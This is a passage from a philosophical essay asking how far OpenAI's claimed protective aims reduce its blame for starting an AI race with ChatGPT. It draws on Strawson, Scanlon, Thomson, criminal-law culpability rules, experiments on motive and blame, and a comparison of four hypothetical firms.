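Now suppose OpenAI had limited ChatGPT to 100,000 users in December 2022, while millions were trying to join. A protective company might have done this with a probability of 50 per cent, and a commercial one with a probability of only 10 per cent. Her confidence should then rise to about 83 per cent. Restraint is stronger evidence of motive when there is little outside pressure to show it.

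OpenAI has also changed since 2022. Brundage and Leike have left, the company is far richer, its models are much more dangerous, and its leaders know more. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman says it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. He may care more about caution than he did when he launched ChatGPT, or he may care just as much and see more reason for it.

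Even if OpenAI had ignored every warning in 2026, it would be unfair to conclude that it was insincere in 2022, because success and competition can weaken a real commitment. A defender can add that OpenAI had always planned to become more careful later, but an insincere company could have announced the same plan, since it postponed the sacrifices.

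## How far a good intention lowers blame for an unjustified harm

Suppose OpenAI sincerely wanted to give society time to adapt, but was wrong to open ChatGPT to everyone at once, either because it took too little care or because the danger was out of proportion to the good. Its intention can't justify the release, but may still lower its blame, as the speeding driver's anxiety for her barely hurt passenger lowered hers.

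The argument for mitigation is short:

1. How much blame someone deserves for a harm depends on the regard she showed for other people in causing it.
2. Sincerely trying to protect people shows regard for them.
3. So someone who causes a harm while sincerely trying to protect people deserves less blame than someone who causes the same harm without caring about them.

Both premises are roughly true, but each needs a qualification that weakens the conclusion.

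### Blame and regard for others

The first premise goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson imagined someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if she was trying to help him as if she did it out of contempt, but he would resent the contempt far more. He thought we demand some goodwill or regard from the people we deal with, and resent them when they don't show it.

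Strawson divided the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. Someone who pleads that she didn't know, or that it was the only way, accepts that she is a responsible adult but claims that she showed proper regard despite the injury. Someone who pleads that the culprit is only a child, or is seriously ill, asks us not to demand the usual regard from that person. An appeal to OpenAI's protective aim is closer to the first kind of plea. But a company that took too little care can claim to have shown only some of the regard we demand.

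Philosophers call theories of this kind *quality-of-will* accounts. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim although he believes it is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim as a person, even though his principles are terrible. By similar reasoning, a company may state good principles and still deserve blame if its decisions show little concern for people.

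But blame depends on more than regard. In *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, De Mesel says that Strawson himself later listed other conditions of responsibility, including knowledge and the ability to do otherwise. Carelessness is a particular problem for quality-of-will accounts. A devoted nurse may misread a label at the end of a long shift and give her patient the wrong drug. Caring more might not have made her read it twice. If she deserves any blame, it is partly because nurses should check labels and she could have done so.

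The first premise is therefore too simple, but a weaker version is enough for the argument. If two people cause the same harm, know the same things and have the same chance to avoid it, the one who showed more regard for others deserves less blame.

The second premise is true, but a kind aim shows only that someone has some regard for others, not how much. Suppose the woman in Strawson's example sees the man's hand on the ground and steps on it anyway, because walking round it would take two seconds and she is hurrying to help him up. He can accept that she meant well and still ask why she didn't walk round. Taking those two seconds would have shown her regard for him more clearly.

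A good aim also lowers blame less if it made little difference to what the person did. If OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT that November even without the aim of preparing society, the aim did not make it behave more carefully than a purely commercial company. It still lowers the blame a little, because caring about people but acting carelessly is better than not caring about them.

### Care without consultation or caution

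Imagine a woman who fears that a wildfire will reach her street. Without telling anyone, she burns the dry brush behind the houses so that a later fire will have no fuel there. The wind turns, and her fire damages a neighbour's home.

She wanted to protect her neighbours, but she gave them no say in a risk she imposed on them. Strawson noted that an injury sometimes lies mainly in the attitude an action expresses, as with deliberate rudeness. Her neighbours could therefore resent her decision even if their houses had survived. People who never agreed to a faster AI race can make the same complaint about a company that says it was thinking of their future.

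The public had no say in the launch, and OpenAI could at least have consulted governments and outside experts, just as the woman could have rung the fire brigade. OpenAI might reply that the launch gave the public more of a say than secrecy would have, because people can't form an opinion about a technology they have never heard of. That is true, but only of decisions made after the launch.

Now suppose she is a retired firefighter. She knows how quickly the wind can turn, so we expect more care from her than from someone who has never seen a brush fire. OpenAI likewise knew more than most companies about the dangers of an AI race, and had written about them in its charter. Holding this knowledge against OpenAI might give companies a reason not to study dangers, or to keep quiet about them. We should not blame OpenAI for naming the danger. But a company that avoids studying a danger to escape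 blame is also at fault.

Experts owe more care, whatever their aims. A firefighter who burned brush for fun would deserve more blame than one who did it to save a street. But a well-meaning firefighter might deserve more blame than a thoughtless teenager who lit the same fire, because the firefighter understood the risk much better. Similarly, even if OpenAI's aim lowers its blame, the company could still be more culpable than a less informed firm with no protective aim.

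A good cause can also make people careless. The woman may be so sure she is saving the street that she doesn't check the weather forecast. Her wish to protect people is then part of the reason she harms them, so it seems odd to give her credit for that wish.

We might still forgive her sooner than someone who didn't check because he was bored. She wanted the houses to survive, so she would probably have put the fire out if a neighbour had shown her the forecast. But that wish gave her a better reason than anyone else to check the forecast herself. If she didn't, she may have cared less than she thought, or she may have treated her good intention as evidence that her plan was good. The second mistake is common and doesn't require ill will. It is harder to forgive when somebody has had years to examine the plan, as OpenAI had with staged release.

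A protective aim can still lower blame despite these objections. Even if the woman consulted nobody, knew the danger and ignored the forecast, she would deserve less blame than someone who did the same because they wanted to watch the houses burn. But the objections reduce the difference in blame between her and someone who didn't care what happened to the houses.

### Why intention rarely decides whether an act is wrong

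The argument for mitigation assumes that we can judge an act separately from the person who did it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this separation in *Self-Defense* (1991) with the example of a pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks whether he may do it. Thomson thought it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on whether he would intend to destroy the factory or to kill the children, because he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war.

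Similarly, suppose an OpenAI director had asked in November 2022 whether it was permissible to launch ChatGPT. It would have been strange to answer that it was if the company wanted to prepare society, but not if the company wanted to launch before Anthropic, since the immediate effects would have been the same. The director needed to know how likely a race was, how much the public would learn, and whether a smaller launch would do nearly as well.

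T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He thought that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, while the agent's own reasons affect what the act means to other people. If a man visits a friend in hospital only because he hopes to inherit her house, his visit is permissible. But if she learns why he came, she has good reason to think differently of him.

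Scanlon allowed that intentions sometimes affect whether an act is permissible too, partly because they help predict what someone will do next. A company that wanted a race would probably go on to goad its rivals, so its intention would be a reason to expect more harm from the launch. Intentions also matter when someone makes a promise, because it is wrong to promise something one does not intend to do. If OpenAI had never meant to change its plans when the dangers grew, its 2023 promise would have been wrong from the start.

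Defenders of double effect think Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, distinguishes types of act from individual people's acts. On a view of this kind, we can ask whether there is an acceptable plan for bombing the town in which the children's deaths are only a side effect. If there is, a cruel pilot may be permitted to fly the same mission as a decent one, so the doctrine would not make permission depend on the pilot's character.

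This reply may save the doctrine, but it doesn't help OpenAI much. If the release was unjustified because the company took too few precautions, even the best plan for releasing ChatGPT in that way would have had the same fault. Thomson, Scanlon and FitzPatrick could therefore agree that OpenAI's sincerity doesn't make the release justified.

Someone can intend harm and still have a good attitude toward the person harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who apologises as she probes for the spot that hurts. She intends to cause pain so that she can locate the problem, but she shows her patient no disrespect. Someone who forgets to warn a patient about a side effect intends no pain but may show less respect. Deciding whether OpenAI used the race as a means therefore doesn't settle how much regard it had for the public.

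Scanlon also had an unusual theory of blame. He thought that to blame someone is to judge that her attitudes have damaged her relationship with others, and to change one's own attitude to her accordingly, for example by trusting her less or no longer confiding in her. If OpenAI meant well but was careless, the public would have little reason to doubt its good intentions, but it would have a reason to stop trusting the company to decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

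### How criminal law treats a good motive

Launching a chatbot is not a crime, but criminal lawyers have had to define degrees of fault precisely enough for juries to apply them. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) contains a set of model laws that an association of American judges, lawyers and scholars adopted in 1962. By 1983, it had influenced 34 states' new criminal codes. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), its rules on culpability have had more influence than any of its others. In section 2.02, it defines four mental states, here with a race as the harm:

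- A company acts *purposely* if it wants to cause a race.
- It acts *knowingly* if it is aware that a race is practically certain to follow.
- It acts *recklessly* if it consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a race.
- It acts *negligently* if it is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it.

Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks four mental states from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A small misjudgment is not enough for either, though it can still deserve ordinary moral blame.

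The definitions contain little about why someone acted, but a court deciding whether a risk was bad enough for recklessness or negligence has to consider the "nature and purpose" of the conduct. The driver whose passenger is bleeding to death may therefore not be reckless, though she would be if she took the same risk to show off. If the risk was too great even to save her passenger, she is reckless despite her good intention.

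Section 3.02 contains a defence called *choice of evils*. It covers someone who believes she must break the law to avoid a harm, provided that this harm is greater than the one the law exists to prevent. For example, a farmer might be justified in burning a neighbour's field to stop a wildfire from reaching a town. But if he carelessly started the wildfire, or carelessly misjudged whether burning the field was necessary, he loses the defence against any charge for which carelessness is enough. He may still keep it against a charge that requires him to have done wrong purposely.

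This limit is relevant to AI companies that defend each release of a powerful model by saying that less responsible rivals would otherwise set the pace of the race. If a company's own carelessness helped start the race, the company can't use the race to clear itself completely. It can reasonably say that it was careless and not malicious. It can also say that someone has to deal with the emergency now, whoever caused it, just as the farmer should still try to save the town.

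The explanatory notes to the *Model Penal Code* describe something close to mitigation. If a man purposely kills someone because he negligently believes he must do so to save his own life, the notes treat him like someone who killed through negligence, not like an ordinary murderer. His honest belief lowers the grade of his offence, but he is still at fault for forming it negligently. By analogy, a company that sincerely but carelessly believed early release would protect people would deserve blame for the careless belief, but not for wanting to endanger anyone.

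The federal government and most states have not enacted a general choice-of-evils defence, according to Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity*, and the states that have one restrict it. Hawaii's version (*Choice of evils*, Hawaii Revised Statutes) applies only if the harm to be avoided is imminent. A company that released a chatbot in 2022 to prepare people for AGI would fail that test, because nobody knew whether AGI was years or decades away. The requirement makes sense because people who have time can usually find a safer way to avoid the harm, or ask somebody else before they act.

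Motive affects the sentence more than the verdict. In *Motive's Role in Criminal Punishment*, Hessick (2006) calls it a traditional consideration at sentencing, though she thinks the law treats it inconsistently and incompletely. Williams, Votruba and Eagle (2025) cite her work in *Why Motive Matters* when they explain that a good motive alone is no defence to most crimes. Someone who smothers her grandmother to end her pain is as guilty of murder as someone who does it for money. But a judge may sentence them differently, and the US Supreme Court accepted in 1993 that motive is an important factor in sentencing. Lawmakers seldom list the motives that should reduce a sentence. One exception is the Code's death penalty provision, under which a murderer's belief that he had a moral justification counts in his favour.

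So criminal law treats a good motive roughly as the argument for mitigation does. The match is not perfect, because judges also want to prevent future crimes. A judge might give a longer sentence to someone who killed out of sincere conviction because he is likely to do it again, even if he is not especially blameworthy. Similarly, a company convinced that its releases protect humanity might need closer supervision than a more cynical one that will stop when the releases no longer make money.

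### Experiments on motive and blame

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how ordinary people judge side effects. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

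Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent thought the chairman had caused it intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the other group thought he had helped intentionally. Knobe then told 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring whether this puts them into the enemy's line of fire or takes them out of it. 77 per cent thought he had intentionally put them in danger, but only 30 per cent thought he had intentionally taken them out of it. Across both experiments, people rated blame for bad side effects at an average of 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, and praise for good ones at 1.4.

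Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman study with nearly 8,000 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018) and found a difference at least as large as the original. But the chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a company that regretted the harm it caused.

Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian tested a more sympathetic character in 2008. In their story, a city planner approves a programme to clean up pollution although it will put people out of work, and says he feels terrible about the lost jobs. Most people said he did not increase unemployment intentionally, although he knew about this bad effect. The planner had both a better goal and more regret than the chairman, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically call a bad side effect intentional.

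Motives also affect blame for accidents. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment that Mark Alicke published in 1992, in which a man has a car accident while speeding home. Some participants read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present, and others that he wanted to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine blamed him more and were more likely to name him as the main cause of the accident, although his reason for speeding made no difference to the collision. In 2012 Janice Nadler and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found similar effects for accidental deaths.

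Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a widely used theory, the *path model of blame*, in 2014. According to the model, once people decide that someone caused a bad event, they consider whether she did it intentionally. If she did, they consider her reasons. If she didn't, they consider whether she had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Most people would presumably think OpenAI launched ChatGPT intentionally but did not intend a dangerous race. If they follow the model, their blame for the race will depend mainly on whether the company should and could have prevented it, and less on its reasons for the launch.

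Good intentions that seem mixed with self-interest can also make people more critical. George Newman and Daylian Cain called this *tainted altruism* in a 2014 paper. In one of their stories, a man volunteers where a woman works because he wants to win her affection. People thought worse of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, although he did more good at the shelter. The effect weakened when the researchers prompted people to consider that he could have done no charitable work at all. A company that combines a public mission with a profitable product may meet the same reaction. Critics of OpenAI should therefore check whether they would be equally hard on a firm that had never mentioned the public good.

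These experiments describe how people blame, but they can't show how much blame anyone deserves. People's moral opinions may be some evidence about morality, since we have few other places to start. But Alicke's participants let a motive affect their judgment of what caused a crash, which is a mistake whatever the right theory of blame is. A company could likewise get less blame than it deserves because its good aims make people underestimate its part in causing the AI race.

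Williams and colleagues suggest that people evolved to care so much about motives because motives help us estimate how much of her own welfare someone would give up for ours, and therefore how likely she is to exploit us later. In experiments on this trade-off, people choose between money for themselves and money for a friend. Someone who gives up $15 so that her friend can have $10 puts more weight on the friend's welfare than someone who would give up only $5.

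On this account, our minds evolved to make such estimates about people in groups of 25 to 200, so we could have reason to be careful when judging a company with millions of users, whose managers may change before it faces the same choice again. The explanation also concerns the future more than the past. It may be sensible to avoid someone who is likely to hurt us, but she does not deserve blame for harm she has not done.

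### Four firms that start the same race

To see how these considerations combine, suppose four AI companies, each in a separate world, open a chatbot to the public and start the same race. In every case the danger is out of proportion to the good, so all four releases are wrong. The companies have similar knowledge of the technology and differ only as follows.

| Firm | Main aim | Did it foresee a race? | What it did to reduce the danger |
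|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Profit, with no concern for the public | Yes, as likely | Nothing |
| Birch | To give society time | Yes, as likely | Limited the number of users, briefed governments and sought an agreement with rivals |
| Cedar | To give society time | Yes, as likely | Nothing |
| Elm | To give society time | No, though it should have | Nothing |

Alder deserves the most blame. It is like Knobe's chairman, except that the chairman was told the harm would happen, while Alder thought it was only likely. Criminal law would count both Alder and Cedar as reckless, because each knowingly took an unjustified risk. But Cedar, unlike Alder, cared about the people it endangered.

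How much less blame Cedar deserves depends on the precautions it rejected. Suppose a waiting list would have halved the danger but prevented Cedar from teaching the public nine tenths of what it hoped to. Cedar might then have refused because it thought the lesson justified the danger, and its protective aim would explain its mistake. But if the waiting list would have sacrificed only a tenth of the lesson, a wish for more users would explain the refusal much better than a wish to protect people. In that case, Cedar would deserve nearly as much blame as Alder.

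The table describes Cedar's aim as sincere, though some people may still think Cedar is worse than Alder because it is a hypocrite. If Cedar advertised its concern for the public while knowing that it would give up nothing for it, it would commit a separate wrong by asking for trust under false pretences. A sincere firm that fails to live up to its aim has let people down, but Alder never gave them any consideration. People may be more disappointed in Cedar, but that partly reflects how much they had expected of it.

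Elm usually deserves less blame than Cedar, because it did not knowingly risk anyone's safety. How much less depends on why it failed to foresee the race. If the danger was hard to see and Elm made an ordinary effort to look, it may deserve very little blame. If an employee warned its managers and they didn't want to hear about it, Elm deserves almost as much blame as Cedar. It could even deserve as much if its managers avoided the question because they suspected the answer.

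Birch deserves the least blame, although it understood the danger better than Elm did. It acted on what it knew and gave up users and publicity to make people safer. Its mistake was to think the remaining danger was acceptable. If a careful and well-informed company could easily have made the same mistake, Birch may be fully excused. If it ignored good evidence because it was attached to its plan, it deserves some blame, but less than the others.

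The usual order, from most blame to least, is therefore Alder, Cedar, Elm and Birch. The first and last places are fairly secure, at least while the firms are equally well informed. Cedar and Elm could swap places, because a firm that is very careless in failing to notice a danger can deserve more blame than one that notices it and takes a small risk.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was like Elm if nobody in charge considered the risk of a race, and like Cedar if somebody did. With GPT-4, it foresaw the danger and took some precautions but rejected others, so it falls between Birch and Cedar.

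### What each firm still owes

Even someone who did nothing wrong may owe something afterwards. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm because leaving would have endangered the ship. The waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but held that the shipowner had to pay the dock's owner $500 for the damage. The shipowner had saved the ship at someone else's expense, so it was fair for the shipowner to pay.

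Following the same principle, the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* provides that a justification in criminal law does not remove any remedy the victim has in civil court. If a justified act can leave someone with obligations to the victim, an unjustified act with a good motive certainly can too. Showing that Birch deserves little blame therefore wouldn't settle whether it owes anything to anyone it harmed.

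All four firms helped cause the race, so each has a duty to help reduce its danger. None has to repair all the harm alone, because its rivals also chose to hurry. Money would be poor compensation, since the victims include everyone who faces a greater risk, and most of them will never know whether the race harmed them. Lost time can't be restored, but a firm can help make the remaining time longer or more useful. It could fund defences that work against many misuses of AI, share safety research with its rivals, and accept outside checks on its own models. It could also offer to slow down if others do, and help work out how each company could verify that the others had kept their word.

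A protective firm has a further reason to do this. If Cedar released its chatbot to give society more time, and then learns that the release left society with less, the same aim should lead it to make up for the lost time. It would be strange for Cedar to cite its concern for the public as a reason to be forgiven, but refuse to act on that concern when doing so became expensive.

The firms should differ more in what they say about the past. Strawson thought that someone who asks for forgiveness is partly admitting that others could properly resent the attitude behind what they did, and partly repudiating that attitude for the future. Alder should admit that it didn't care what happened to people, and it will need to show over several years that this has changed. Cedar should admit that it saw the danger and rejected ways to reduce it. If Cedar apologised as though nobody could have predicted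 the outcome, the apology would be false, and Cedar would have to apologise for that too.

Elm can truthfully say that it didn't foresee the race, but it should find out why and publish enough of the answer for other companies to avoid the same mistake. If its staff had no way to raise the danger before the launch, it should give them one. Even if Birch has no bad attitude to repudiate, it owes people an account of its decision, because without one the public can't easily tell Birch from Cedar. The account should cover the evidence Birch had, the precautions it took and why it thought the remaining danger was acceptable.

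Meeting these obligations doesn't reduce the blame a firm deserved at the time of the launch, because it can't change how much care the firm took then. But it can give people a reason to forgive the firm. Refusing to meet them is a new wrong, and the good intention behind the launch doesn't mitigate it.
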